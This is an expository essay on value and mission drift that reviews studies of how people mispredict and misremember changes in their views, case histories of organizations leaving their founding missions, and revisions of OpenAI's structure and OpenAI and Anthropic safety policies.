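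Molouki and colleagues also looked at the direction of change, where random error matters less because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. They first asked 100 other people whether they would be pleased if each trait or value increased. People generally said yes for all five traits and nine of the ten values, so the researchers counted increases as improvements. The table gives the results for the five-item personality measure over one year, on a scale from 0 to 100. The bottom row is the average of the two groups, weighted by size.

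| Students | Predicted change | Actual change | Predicted minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 who declined | +3.6 | −12.3 | +15.9 |
| 77 who improved | +7.7 | +13.1 | −5.3 |
| All 155 | +5.7 | +0.3 | +5.3 |

The students who declined had on average predicted that they would improve. Those who improved had predicted some improvement, but less than they achieved. The decliners' prediction errors were about three times as large as the improvers'. On every measure, including values and the quiz, people who declined made larger errors than people who improved. Molouki and colleagues conclude that people underestimate change mainly because they neglect the possibility of getting worse.

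Sorting people by how they later changed exaggerates the contrast. A student who happened to rate herself unusually high in the first round was likely to score lower in the second, and she could not have known that her first answers were too high. The bottom row avoids this problem because it covers all the students, who expected to improve by nearly six points on average and hardly improved at all. Across all the measures in both groups, predictions were too optimistic by an average of 0.22 standard deviations.

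Memory showed no such consistent bias. The students surveyed a year apart remembered more improvement than had happened, while the graduates remembered the right amount or too little. Overall, the difference between remembered and actual improvement was close to zero (d = −0.03). Molouki and colleagues suggest that facts limit what people remember more than what they hope for. Someone who wants to know whether she is likely to get worse might therefore learn more from her past than from her expectations.

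For value drift, a tendency to overlook decline would be more serious than a tendency to underestimate change in general. But the study's evidence on this point is weaker for values than for personality, because it counted a rise in the average importance of nearly all the values, including power and hedonism, as an improvement. Someone who rates every value a point higher has not changed their order, and a student could "improve" by this measure while power overtook benevolence. The researchers also asked the graduates which changes they personally considered improvements, and the results were similar, but that does not solve the problem of order.

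The participants were also about 22 years old, an age when values are less settled than they are later, and the intervals were much shorter than the ten years in the original experiments. The optimism found over a year in people's early twenties may therefore not carry over to a decade in middle age.

### The dispute over life satisfaction

The MIDUS panel measured life satisfaction over longer intervals and in older people. In three rounds about nine years apart, participants rated their current life from 0 to 10, along with their life ten years earlier and the life they expected in ten years' time. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used the 2,390 people who had given all the relevant ratings. Of these, 37.7% had correctly predicted how much their rating would change, 26.4% had expected too much change and 35.9% too little. Most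 people were therefore either accurate or expected too much change, and Harris and Busseri presented this as evidence against the illusion.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same panel. They argued that Harris and Busseri had relied on averages, which can hide changes in individuals. When they measured how much each person's life satisfaction had changed, ignoring direction, the changes were larger than participants had predicted. This held for people from their early forties to their early seventies.

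In *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) replied that they had analyzed individuals as well as averages, and that the real disagreement was about the direction of change. When they repeated the analysis ignoring direction, they confirmed that people had changed by an average of 0.97 points, more than the 0.82 they had predicted. When they included direction, they found that people had expected 0.26 points too much improvement. People in their thirties to fifties were too optimistic, those in their sixties were about right, and those in their seventies expected too much decline.

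Both sides are right about the figures. Most people did not underestimate change, but about 58% of those who were wrong did. The average shortfall of 0.15 points is small on a scale of 0 to 10, and it may not be a mistake. Harris and Busseri note that most of the people who expected too little change had predicted none at all, which is how someone would answer if they thought their life might become better or worse but could not tell which. The excess optimism of people under sixty is harder to dismiss, and it agrees with what Molouki and colleagues found in students.

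Life satisfaction is not a value, however, and it can rise or fall with things like health, money and marriage while a person's values stay the same. People may also find it easier to imagine a happier life than a different set of priorities. Harris and Busseri suggest that people regard life satisfaction as more changeable than their character. If so, they might predict changes in the two quite differently.

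### Differences between countries

The pattern is not universal. Guo and Spina gave the questions about values to 135 students in Macau as well as to the British students. The Macau students thought their values would change about as much in the next ten years as they had in the last ten, with averages of 4.67 and 4.68. As in the original experiment, the researchers also had students rate ten values for the present and for ten years earlier or later, then calculated the average change per value. The British students recalled a change of 1.61 points and expected 1.09, while the Macau students recalled 1.18 and expected 1.10.

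On those ratings, the two groups expected practically the same amount of change but differed in how much past change they recalled. Guo and Spina point out that the British students may therefore have overestimated their past change, though the study had no earlier answers to check this against. When asked directly how much their values would change, however, the British students expected less change than the Macau students.

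The contrast also appeared over a single year, so childhood cannot fully explain it. In that study, 47 British students said they had changed more as people in the last year (4.87) than they expected to in the next (3.83). For 66 students in Macau, the figures were 4.39 and 4.36. The samples were small, and the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

Research comparing Japan with the United States also suggests that memory plays a part. *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021) describes work by Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura in which Americans appeared especially prone to the illusion. Their conference summary, *Understanding Personality and Dynamic Life Stories Through a Cultural Lens*, reports that they asked 794 Japanese and 815 Americans about their personality and life satisfaction now, ten years earlier and ten years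 later. The Japanese remembered their earlier lives more favorably than the Americans did. Americans who disparaged their past selves more tended to have higher self-esteem. People who remember themselves as worse than they were will overestimate how much they have improved, so a modest prediction of future change will look like an illusion even if it is correct.

The American panel offers some direct evidence of this. In the first round, people rated their lives at 7.91 on average. In the second, they rated their current lives at 7.98 and their lives ten years earlier at 7.45. They recalled a rise of about half a point, when the actual rise was 0.07.

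### Why people might expect little change

Quoidbach and colleagues proposed two causes of the illusion but tested neither. One is that most people think well of their own character and values, and like to believe that they know themselves, so they don't welcome the prospect of change. The other is that people find it harder to imagine a new self than to remember an old one, and mistake this difficulty for evidence that change is unlikely. Only the first explanation implies that people who dislike themselves should be largely free of the illusion. Jarrett objects that the first explanation overlooks how common self-doubt and pessimism are.

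Guo and Spina tested another explanation, based on how distant the past and future feel. People assume that more time brings more change, so someone whose past self feels distant may infer that she has changed a lot. The British students did feel further from their past selves than the Macau students did, and people who felt a greater distance reported more change. But among the British, this accounted for only 0.08 points of the 1.14-point gap between past and future change, measured on a seven-point scale. A measure of how favorably students compared themselves with others did not explain the difference between the two countries.

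People may also rely on common beliefs about how adults develop. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek (2022) found that people's expectations depended on the trait. For example, people thought they had become more open to experience but would not become more open in the future, and they viewed traits such as conscientiousness differently. A single bias against imagining change would not produce these differences, though it could operate alongside beliefs about development.

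The largest recent study of such beliefs is Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), *Personality traits are less stable than people think*. They asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90, and compared the answers with eight panels that had followed 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. The Americans thought extraversion changed least of all 25. In the panels, however, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations between those ages, more than life satisfaction, which fell by 0.51. The Americans had a fair idea of which characteristics change most, as their ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual differences between 15 and 90, but they ranked all five main personality traits as more stable than they are.

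People who believe that personality hardly changes in anyone may predict little change in their own without wanting to flatter themselves. But the study compared characteristics with one another. It could not establish how much change people expect in absolute terms, because their ratings from 0 to 11 cannot be converted to standard deviations.

The survey did not cover values either. The closest measure to a value in the panels was the importance of religion, which the Americans did not rate. They also judged the population, not themselves. Wright and colleagues note that people generally expect others to change more than they will themselves, so the Americans might have expected even less change in their own personalities.

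## Experiments on whether people notice that their views have changed

A person who fails to predict a change in her views might still notice it afterwards. To do so, she has to compare her present views with her earlier ones, which she usually knows only from memory. Researchers can test that memory by recording people's opinions, changing them, and then asking people what they used to think. In such experiments, people who have changed their minds tend to remember their earlier opinions as closer to their new ones than they were, which is called recall bias.

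### Students who forgot which side they had been on

George Goethals and Richard Reckman published the best-known of these experiments in 1973, and Nisbett and Wilson describe it in a 1977 review. Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children to racially integrate schools. A week or two later they put the students into groups of three who agreed about busing. A fourth student in each group secretly worked for the researchers and argued persistently for the other side. The opponents of busing became much more moderate, and most of the supporters turned against it.

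The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned them that they would check the answers against the first survey. On average, the original supporters remembered having been opponents, and more strongly opposed than the original opponents remembered being. No student reported that the discussion had changed their position. Most said it had made them more aware of the issues or had given them support for what they already thought.

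A control group recalled its original opinions accurately, but this is little reason to trust people's memory of their earlier views after those views have changed. A student whose opinion has not changed can give the right answer by reporting her present opinion, without remembering anything.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, in which students wrote essays against their own views. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the position they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

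Both experiments changed people's opinions quickly and on purpose. *Stability and change in political attitudes* (Markus, 1986) studied changes that happened in ordinary life. American parents and their grown children stated their political positions in 1973 and tried to recall them in 1982. On most issues, the position they recalled was closer to their 1982 position than to the one they had given in 1973. The exception was their overall rating of themselves as liberal or conservative, so people may remember a broad outlook better than a view on one policy.

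Faulty memory may not explain all of the mismatch. As Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) recount, the political scientist Philip Converse found that some people's answers to survey questions varied almost randomly over time. If someone picked her 1973 answer more or less at random, she had no real opinion to remember.

### How much of a change people miss

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, give the clearest figures for the size of the error. At the start of a semester they asked students to rate, from 1 to 9, how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. They invited back only those who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9. Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 of these students read a text of about 1,900 words about the research, arguing either for or against spanking. After a short break and some tests on the text, they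 rated their belief again and handed in the sheet. They then tried to circle the number they had chosen at the start of the semester. A second experiment, with 117 students, followed nearly the same plan.

The table gives the average ratings. Wolfe and Williams reversed the scale for students who had believed in spanking, so for every student, 1 is the strongest form of their original belief and 9 is the strongest form of the opposite belief.

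| Experiment and text | Original belief | Belief after reading | Original belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First, supporting text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Second, supporting text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read an opposing text changed their belief by 1.79 points but remembered their original belief as only 0.44 points from their new one. About three-quarters of the change was missing from their memory, and the fraction was the same in the second experiment.

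Some of that error would probably have occurred without any persuasion. Students who read a text that supported their belief also misremembered their original position, by 0.42 points. The researchers had picked people with strong answers, and some would have given a milder answer on another day. Subtracting this group's figures from those of students who read the opposing text leaves a change of about 1.4 points and a recall error of about 0.9, so students still missed roughly two-thirds of the change that the opposing text caused.

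Understanding the text better did not seem to help students recall what they had believed. Those who recognized more of its sentences, or could list more of its evidence, were no more accurate, though the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

The averages after reading were still below the midpoint of 5, so the typical student had become less sure but had not switched sides. Wolfe and Williams also chose spanking as the topic because they expected few students to have children or firm views on it. Jarrett (2017) warns in *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, that the results would probably differ for extreme or deeply held beliefs.

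### Ross's theory of how people reconstruct their past views

The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people work out their past views instead of looking them up. They start from what they think now. Then they apply an assumption about whether that kind of view tends to change, and adjust their answer accordingly. In simplified form:

remembered view = present view − assumed change

error in memory = actual change − assumed change

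Suppose a man's support for strict policing has risen from 4 to 6. If he assumes his politics have been stable, he will remember his earlier support as a 6 and notice no change. Ross explained Goethals and Reckman's results this way. The theory also explains why the control group remembered accurately, since its members were right to assume their views had been stable.

The same process produces the opposite error when people assume a change that did not happen. If the man's support has been 6 all along but he believes that people become stricter as they get older, he may remember a 4. People are likely to make this error about traits that they expect to change with age or to improve after a course or therapy. In a 1984 study by Michael Conway and Ross, students who had taken a study-skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, although the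 course had done little for their grades. The American adults who remembered their lives ten years earlier as less satisfying than they had reported then may have made the same error.

Knowing about recall bias is therefore not enough to correct for it. A person would also need to know whether she had assumed too little change or too much, which requires knowing how much she really changed.

People might also distort their memories to look consistent. If so, stating a new opinion first should make the distortion worse, because they then have an opinion to be consistent with. Hessler, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs*, tested this with texts about whether violence on television causes real violence. Some students stated their current belief before recalling the old one, and others stated it afterwards. The average recall error was 1.47 points in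 the first group and 1.98 in the second. This difference is the opposite of what the explanation predicts, and it is small enough to be chance. Goethals and Reckman's students also had reason not to misreport their old views, since they knew that the researchers had their original answers.

In both of Hessler's groups, students' current beliefs predicted what they recalled believing earlier, but their actual earlier beliefs did not. This fits Ross's theory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had selected people with strong views, so the earlier ratings hardly differed and could not have predicted much.

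Failing to notice a change may also make people less curious. Students with larger recall errors were less interested in reading more articles on either side of the television violence debate, with a correlation of about −.26. Denison (2019) reports a similar link in *Awareness of Belief Change About Gun Control Predicts Information Seeking*. Someone who thinks arguments never change her mind may see little point in reading them. Alternatively, people who are interested in a subject may remember their earlier views on it better.

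### Choice blindness

People often fail to notice when someone reverses a record of their opinions, a failure researchers call choice blindness. This suggests that they can't reliably check the record against a stored copy of their views. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people in Sweden a paper survey of moral statements to agree or disagree with. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that a person who had agreed that something should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. When the researchers asked participants to explain their answers, including the two reversed ones, 69 percent missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

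In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues repeated the trick with political questions during a Swedish election campaign. They altered people's replies to move them towards the rival political bloc. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes.

These rates probably overstate how often people fail to notice a reversal. The 69% includes people who caught one reversal and missed the other. Some participants may have noticed that something was wrong but kept quiet out of politeness, or assumed that they had misread the question the first time. A single changed word is also easy to skim past. And many people have no settled opinion on some of the issues in a survey, so they may be inventing reasons for an answer that meant little to them.

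These figures don't include a comparison with people who saw their real answers. Wolfe, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of past beliefs influences current beliefs*, included one in an experiment on gun control. Students rated its effectiveness and, some weeks later, read a text on the subject. The researchers then asked them to confirm their earlier answers, supposedly to check that the data matched. Some saw their real answer and others saw its opposite. In an early report of the experiment, *Does Misinformation About Past Beliefs Influence Current Beliefs?* (Wolfe, Williams and colleagues, 2020), 91% of those shown their real answer accepted it, as did 80% of those shown the opposite.

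If half the answers in a file are forged, a student's confirmation that an answer is hers raises the chance that it is genuine only from 50% to 53% (0.91 ÷ (0.91 + 0.80)). Students may have confirmed some forged answers out of politeness, since the request looked like routine paperwork, but their confirmation is still poor evidence that an answer is genuine.

Accepting a false answer did not change what the students then said they believed about gun control. But in Strandberg and colleagues' *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), participants' attitudes shifted towards the forged answers and were still shifted a week later. The shift was larger among those who had argued for the forged position. So forged records can change people's opinions in some conditions, and having to defend the forged answers seems to make this more likely.

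### What a dated record can add

An agent that infers its past views from its present ones will usually conclude that it has not changed, even when it has. A record made before the change provides a check that does not depend on the agent's memory. The researchers in these experiments could detect recall bias only because they had kept such records.

A true reminder of an earlier belief may also undo part of the change. In the experiment on television violence, an experimenter read a third group of students their original answers before asking for their current belief. These students had moved by 1.72 points, compared with 2.51 and 2.73 in the groups without a reminder. *Information about Past Beliefs Influences Current Beliefs* (Hart, Russell and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect for gun control, where true reminders reduced the change and false ones had no effect. A true reminder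 may bring back the reasons for the old belief, which a false one could not do. Hessler and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the students wanted to look consistent in front of the experimenter. In that case, the reminder changed what they reported more than what they believed.

A record of past views is much more useful if it contains a series of dated answers to the same questions, because a single answer is a noisy measure. The agent should not be able to edit the record, and someone else should keep a copy, since the gun control experiment suggests that people are bad at spotting a forgery of their own views. An AI system that can rewrite its stored notes has the same problem, even if it turns out to be better than people at reporting its own changes. The record cannot settle whether a change was drift, because the agent still judges the change by its present values.

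Most of this evidence concerns opinions on single issues, which are less central to a person than her values. The main evidence on values comes from Molouki and colleagues, who found that students remembered less change than their earlier answers showed across a set of measures that included values. People may remember their deepest commitments better than their views on spanking, because they have acted on those commitments and talked about them for years. But values tend to change slowly, without a memorable argument or event, and many people will have no clear earlier statement of their values to remember.

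## Case histories of organizations that left their founding missions

An organization keeps better records of its past aims than a person does. Its members can consult the founding charter, minutes and accounts instead of relying on memory. Yet in the best-known cases of mission drift, many members did not notice that their organization had changed, and some who did defended the change as necessary.

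Several of these cases involve goal displacement, in which a means, such as a rule, a budget or survival, becomes an organization's goal. Sociologists worked out how this happens mainly by studying individual organizations.

### Party leaders who came to serve the party

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels published a study of Europe's socialist parties that focused on the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), the first socialist party with a million members. Michels had belonged to the SPD from 1902 to 1907. The party demanded democracy for everyone, but a small group of salaried officials ran it, and it had grown cautious.

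Michels, in *Political Parties* (1966 edition), traces this to growth. Small workers' groups could control their leaders closely. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, a leader needed four-fifths of the votes to win office and a document signed by every member to negotiate with employers. Some English unions chose delegates by lot. But as unions and parties grew, their work came to require legal knowledge and public speaking skills, so they began to train specialists. The SPD opened a school for officials in Berlin in 1906. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 were experienced employees of the movement, 49 found jobs in it as soon as they finished, and 40 went back to manual labor.

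Members who could no longer follow the details had to rely on summary reports. Their control over the leaders became "purely fictitious", although nobody had changed the party's rules. The leaders had come to depend on the party for their income and standing. The encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* describes how the party stopped being a means to revolution for them and became an end in itself.

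Michels has better evidence about who held power than about what those people wanted. A small group of officials could run a party undemocratically and still aim at socialism. But officials who earn their living from a party have a reason to avoid anything that could destroy it, such as a revolution. In August 1914 the SPD's deputies voted to fund Germany's war, partly because they feared the government would otherwise suppress the party. That fits Michels's theory, though many deputies were also patriots who believed Germany was defending itself.

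Michels thought that "only a few and exceptional minds" would ever be fully aware of the leaders' power. Orthodox Marxists in the party insisted that it had no leaders, only employees, which he thought hid the danger from the members. But he also describes radicals who saw the loss of democracy and accepted it. They argued that only a strong organization could achieve socialism, so the party had to give up democracy if it conflicted with organization. They believed they were still pursuing the same goal by different means.

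Robert Michels called his conclusion a law: "Who says organization, says oligarchy." Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts only that professional functionaries tend to take over large parties. Michels's study relies so heavily on one party that it can support little more than a tendency.

### Rules that became ends

The officials Michels described had something to gain, but in a 1940 essay the American sociologist Robert Merton explained how an official can lose sight of an organization's purpose without any selfish motive. He reprinted the essay in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957).

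A large agency works only if its officials follow the rules reliably, so it encourages them to feel strongly about doing so. It aims for a stronger feeling than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than the expected load. Over time, officials transfer their loyalty from the agency's purpose to the rules themselves. When a case comes up that a rule wasn't written for, the official applies it anyway, even if that defeats the rule's purpose. The devotion that makes the agency efficient in general therefore also makes it fail in unusual cases. Pensions and promotion by seniority add to the effect by rewarding caution.

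Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Richard Byrd over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that his trip to Antarctica had broken his residence, although he had travelled on an American ship, as a member of an American expedition, to a base on land that Americans claimed.

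This example is less clear than Merton suggests. The naturalization bureau explained that treating the base as American soil would mean taking a position on an international question outside its authority. Its officials may have been attached to the rule for its own sake, or they may have been sensibly avoiding a territorial dispute. The essay illustrates a plausible mechanism but does not test how often it operates.

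Merton also explains why officials rarely notice the problem. They feel that the rules are morally right, so they do not ask whether the rules still work. He thought people seldom fully recognize the problem unless they have stopped seeing the rules this way. Officials resist change partly out of self-interest, but he thought pride in doing the job properly mattered more, so an auditor looking for corruption would miss the problem.

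### The Tennessee Valley Authority and its allies

An organization can also take on the aims of outsiders whose support it needs. Philip Selznick described this in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress created the TVA in 1933 as a public corporation to control floods, supply electricity and develop a poor region covering parts of seven states.

The TVA had powerful opponents, including private electricity companies and rival government departments, and it needed support in the valley. It therefore ran its farm program through the state agricultural colleges and their local agents, who had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mostly represented better-off farmers. Selznick called this kind of arrangement co-optation, meaning that an organization brings outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its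 stability or existence.

The strategy worked, but the colleges' allies gained influence over policy well beyond farming. Reformers had created the TVA to help a poor region, yet according to Selznick, its agricultural staff sided against other reformers at the Farm Security Administration, a federal agency that helped poor tenant farmers, and resisted the federal Soil Conservation Service. The TVA also gave up its policy of buying wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use.

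The TVA's chairman, David Lilienthal, presented the arrangement as a model of local democracy in his book *Democracy on the March* (1944). Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance*, an essay on Lilienthal, calls the book partly propaganda that passed off political bargains as principles in order to stop cabinet departments from absorbing the TVA. But employees came to believe the book's account. They thought they succeeded because of their vision and flexibility, when careful hiring tests, good accounting and close control of construction had mattered more. Engineers took pride in changing plans on site.

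Asterisk argues that these habits did serious damage in the 1970s, when the TVA was building nuclear reactors with less skilled staff and poor documentation. Every reactor ran far over budget and had serious safety violations. Other American utilities also overspent heavily on reactors in that decade, so the TVA's opinion of itself cannot fully explain what went wrong. Still, a justification that managers wrote for outsiders can shape how insiders judge their own work and make it harder for them to see that anything has changed.

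Richard Colignon's *Power Plays* reanalyzes the TVA's early years as a political conflict that some groups won and others lost. If that reading is right, the TVA's farm policy reflects the outcome of that conflict more than the organization's adaptation. Harcourt Morgan, one of the TVA's three original directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee and favored working through the colleges from the start. The directors disagreed about what the TVA was for, so it is hard to say what mission it drifted from.

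### The polio foundation that needed a new cause

Success can also leave an organization without a purpose. President Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. It paid for patients' care and for research, and became known by the name of its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes. By the early 1950s it had 3,100 local chapters, run almost entirely by volunteers. On April 12, 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine, which the foundation had funded, was safe and effective. Polio soon nearly disappeared from the United States.

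The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's members for *The Volunteers* (1957). *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, published in e-Volunteerism, sums up the problem as what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done their job. Sills expected the foundation to take up a new goal, and it announced one a year after the book appeared. Sociologists call this goal succession, which differs from goal displacement because the organization has achieved its old goal and openly chooses another.

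The foundation's leaders anticipated the change. According to a history by the March of Dimes, the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, had been preparing its next move for five years when he announced in July 1958 that its new mission would be to prevent birth defects. He would therefore have begun around 1953, before the vaccine's large field trial. In 1955 newspapers quoted him as saying that the foundation might turn to mental health. He was apparently more certain that the organization should continue than about what it should do, and it used opinion polls to help choose its new mission.

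The foundation changed its mission partly because of money. Dron (2025), in *Defining preventable birth defects*, reports that donations began to fall in 1954, while the foundation was telling the public it had nearly beaten polio. *Marching to a Different Mission*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, adds that the foundation at first broadened its mission, lost donors and volunteers, and recovered after narrowing its focus to birth defects.

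The new cause did not suit the old methods well. Polio was a single disease that one vaccine could prevent, while "birth defects" covered many unrelated conditions, most of which nobody knew how to prevent. Dron argues that the foundation's publicity simplified them into one problem that research could eliminate, although internal documents suggest its staff had some idea of the difficulty. She also notes that the difficulty of finishing the work ensured the program would last.

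It is doubtful whether any of this was drift. The foundation had fulfilled its mission, and its longtime president chose the new one openly. It could have closed, but that would have wasted a network of experienced volunteers who might still help children. However, an organization that looks for a reason to exist treats its own survival as at least part of its purpose.

By the 1970s the foundation was working on healthy pregnancies in general, and in 2005 it added premature birth to its mission statement. Each new cause was close to the previous one, but together they took a polio charity into quite a different field.

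### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

A series of small steps can also lower a standard without anyone intending it. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records and interviewing participants for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

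According to the design, hot gas should never have damaged the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, it eroded one of them. Engineers tested how much erosion a ring could survive, found that the damage was well within the limit, and classified it as an acceptable risk. Similar damage on later flights no longer surprised them. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found that gas had blown past a main ring. That April, gas burned through a main ring and damaged its backup. Each time, engineers and managers analyzed the problem, found reasons to think the joint would hold, and went on flying.

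Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In a hypothetical case, if reviewers approve any damage that is no more than 10% worse than the damage they accepted last time, after ten approvals they could be accepting 2.6 times the original damage (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6) without ever having approved a large increase. They would have seen the total increase if they had compared every flight with the original design.

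The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, criticized officials for arguing that a ring which had eroded by a third of its radius still had a safety factor of three. He replied that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection. The temperature at launch was about 36°F (2°C). Vaughan concluded that managers had followed the safety rules, and that years of accepting damage had made the risk look normal to them. She had expected to find that they broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

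In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in a memo that the seals could cause a catastrophe and cost lives. The organization as a whole missed the danger that some of its members had noticed. NASA's standard for an acceptable risk had drifted, although its mission had not changed. This kind of drift can happen even to an agent with good values.

### OpenAI's changes of structure and wording

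AI companies are organizations too, and two of the leading ones have revised founding commitments within a few years. OpenAI has changed the most.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI begins as a nonprofit. It aims to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". |
| April 2018 | A new charter says that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. |
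| March 2019 | OpenAI sets up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. The first investors can earn at most 100 times what they put in. |
| November 2023 | The nonprofit's board dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returns within days, and most of the directors leave. |
| December 2024 | OpenAI proposes a structure in which the nonprofit would own shares in the business but no longer control it. |
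| May 2025 | After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it says that the nonprofit will keep control. |
| October 2025 | The business becomes a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit receives about 26% of it, and the limit on investors' returns ends. |

The wording of OpenAI's mission statement also changed across its tax returns. The return for 2016 includes a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities", which later returns leave out. By the early 2020s the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", still unconstrained by a need for financial return. The tax return for 2024 omits both "safely" and the phrase about financial return.

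The removal of "safely", which critics focused on, is weak evidence of drift because the new text closely follows the mission statement in the 2018 charter, and the charter has a separate section on safety. The removal of the phrase about financial return is stronger evidence because the organization's structure changed in the same direction.

The attorneys general, who supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the restructuring, attached conditions to it. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a model's release, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The May 2025 reversal and these conditions came from talks with outside officials who had legal power over the company. It is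 doubtful that OpenAI would have kept the nonprofit in control without those officials, since it had proposed the opposite five months earlier.

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity he had given money to. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict was based on timing, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

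OpenAI argues that it still has the same mission and has changed only how it pursues it. It says that building AGI turned out to cost billions of dollars, far more than donors would give, and that a valuable company makes the nonprofit richer. It also published early emails to show that the founders had expected some of the changes. In one from January 2016, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and Musk agreed. Other emails show that Musk discussed a for-profit structure in 2017.

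The emails are fairly good evidence that the founders would have accepted the change to secrecy about research. They are less helpful on profit. Whether the founders would have accepted that change depends on whether freedom from financial pressure was part of the mission or only a way of pursuing it, and the 2015 statement can be read either way. If the founders thought that the need for profit would distort their judgment, then raising billions from investors created the risk they had wanted to avoid.

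Some insiders thought OpenAI had drifted from its founding mission. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised his team 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but dissolved the team less than a year later. Leike's complaint is about what the company did, which is better evidence of mission drift than any change in wording.

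### Revisions of safety policies

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with a stronger emphasis on safety. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the model. The main exception was for an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state's reckless AI program was about to cause a global catastrophe.

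The October 2024 version widened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied its stricter security standard, Anthropic removed some company insiders from the set of attackers that the standard had to stop. Version 3, in February 2026, dropped the general promise to hold back models until the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic now promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. It would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

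Anthropic's defense resembles OpenAI's. It argues that the policy was a means to its mission of helping the world get through the arrival of powerful AI safely, and that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors were racing ahead.

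The argument may be correct, but competitors were also racing ahead in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. Anthropic would also have had a commercial reason to make the same change if its values had drifted, so readers can't tell from the change alone which explanation is right. Each revision looks modest compared with the previous version, as the accepted damage did at NASA, and a reader has to compare the 2026 version with the original to see how much has been lost. Unlike NASA's engineers, Anthropic published each version and explained the main changes, so outsiders could make that comparison.

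OpenAI added a similar exception to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When several companies have such clauses, one company's lower standard can give the others a reason to lower theirs.

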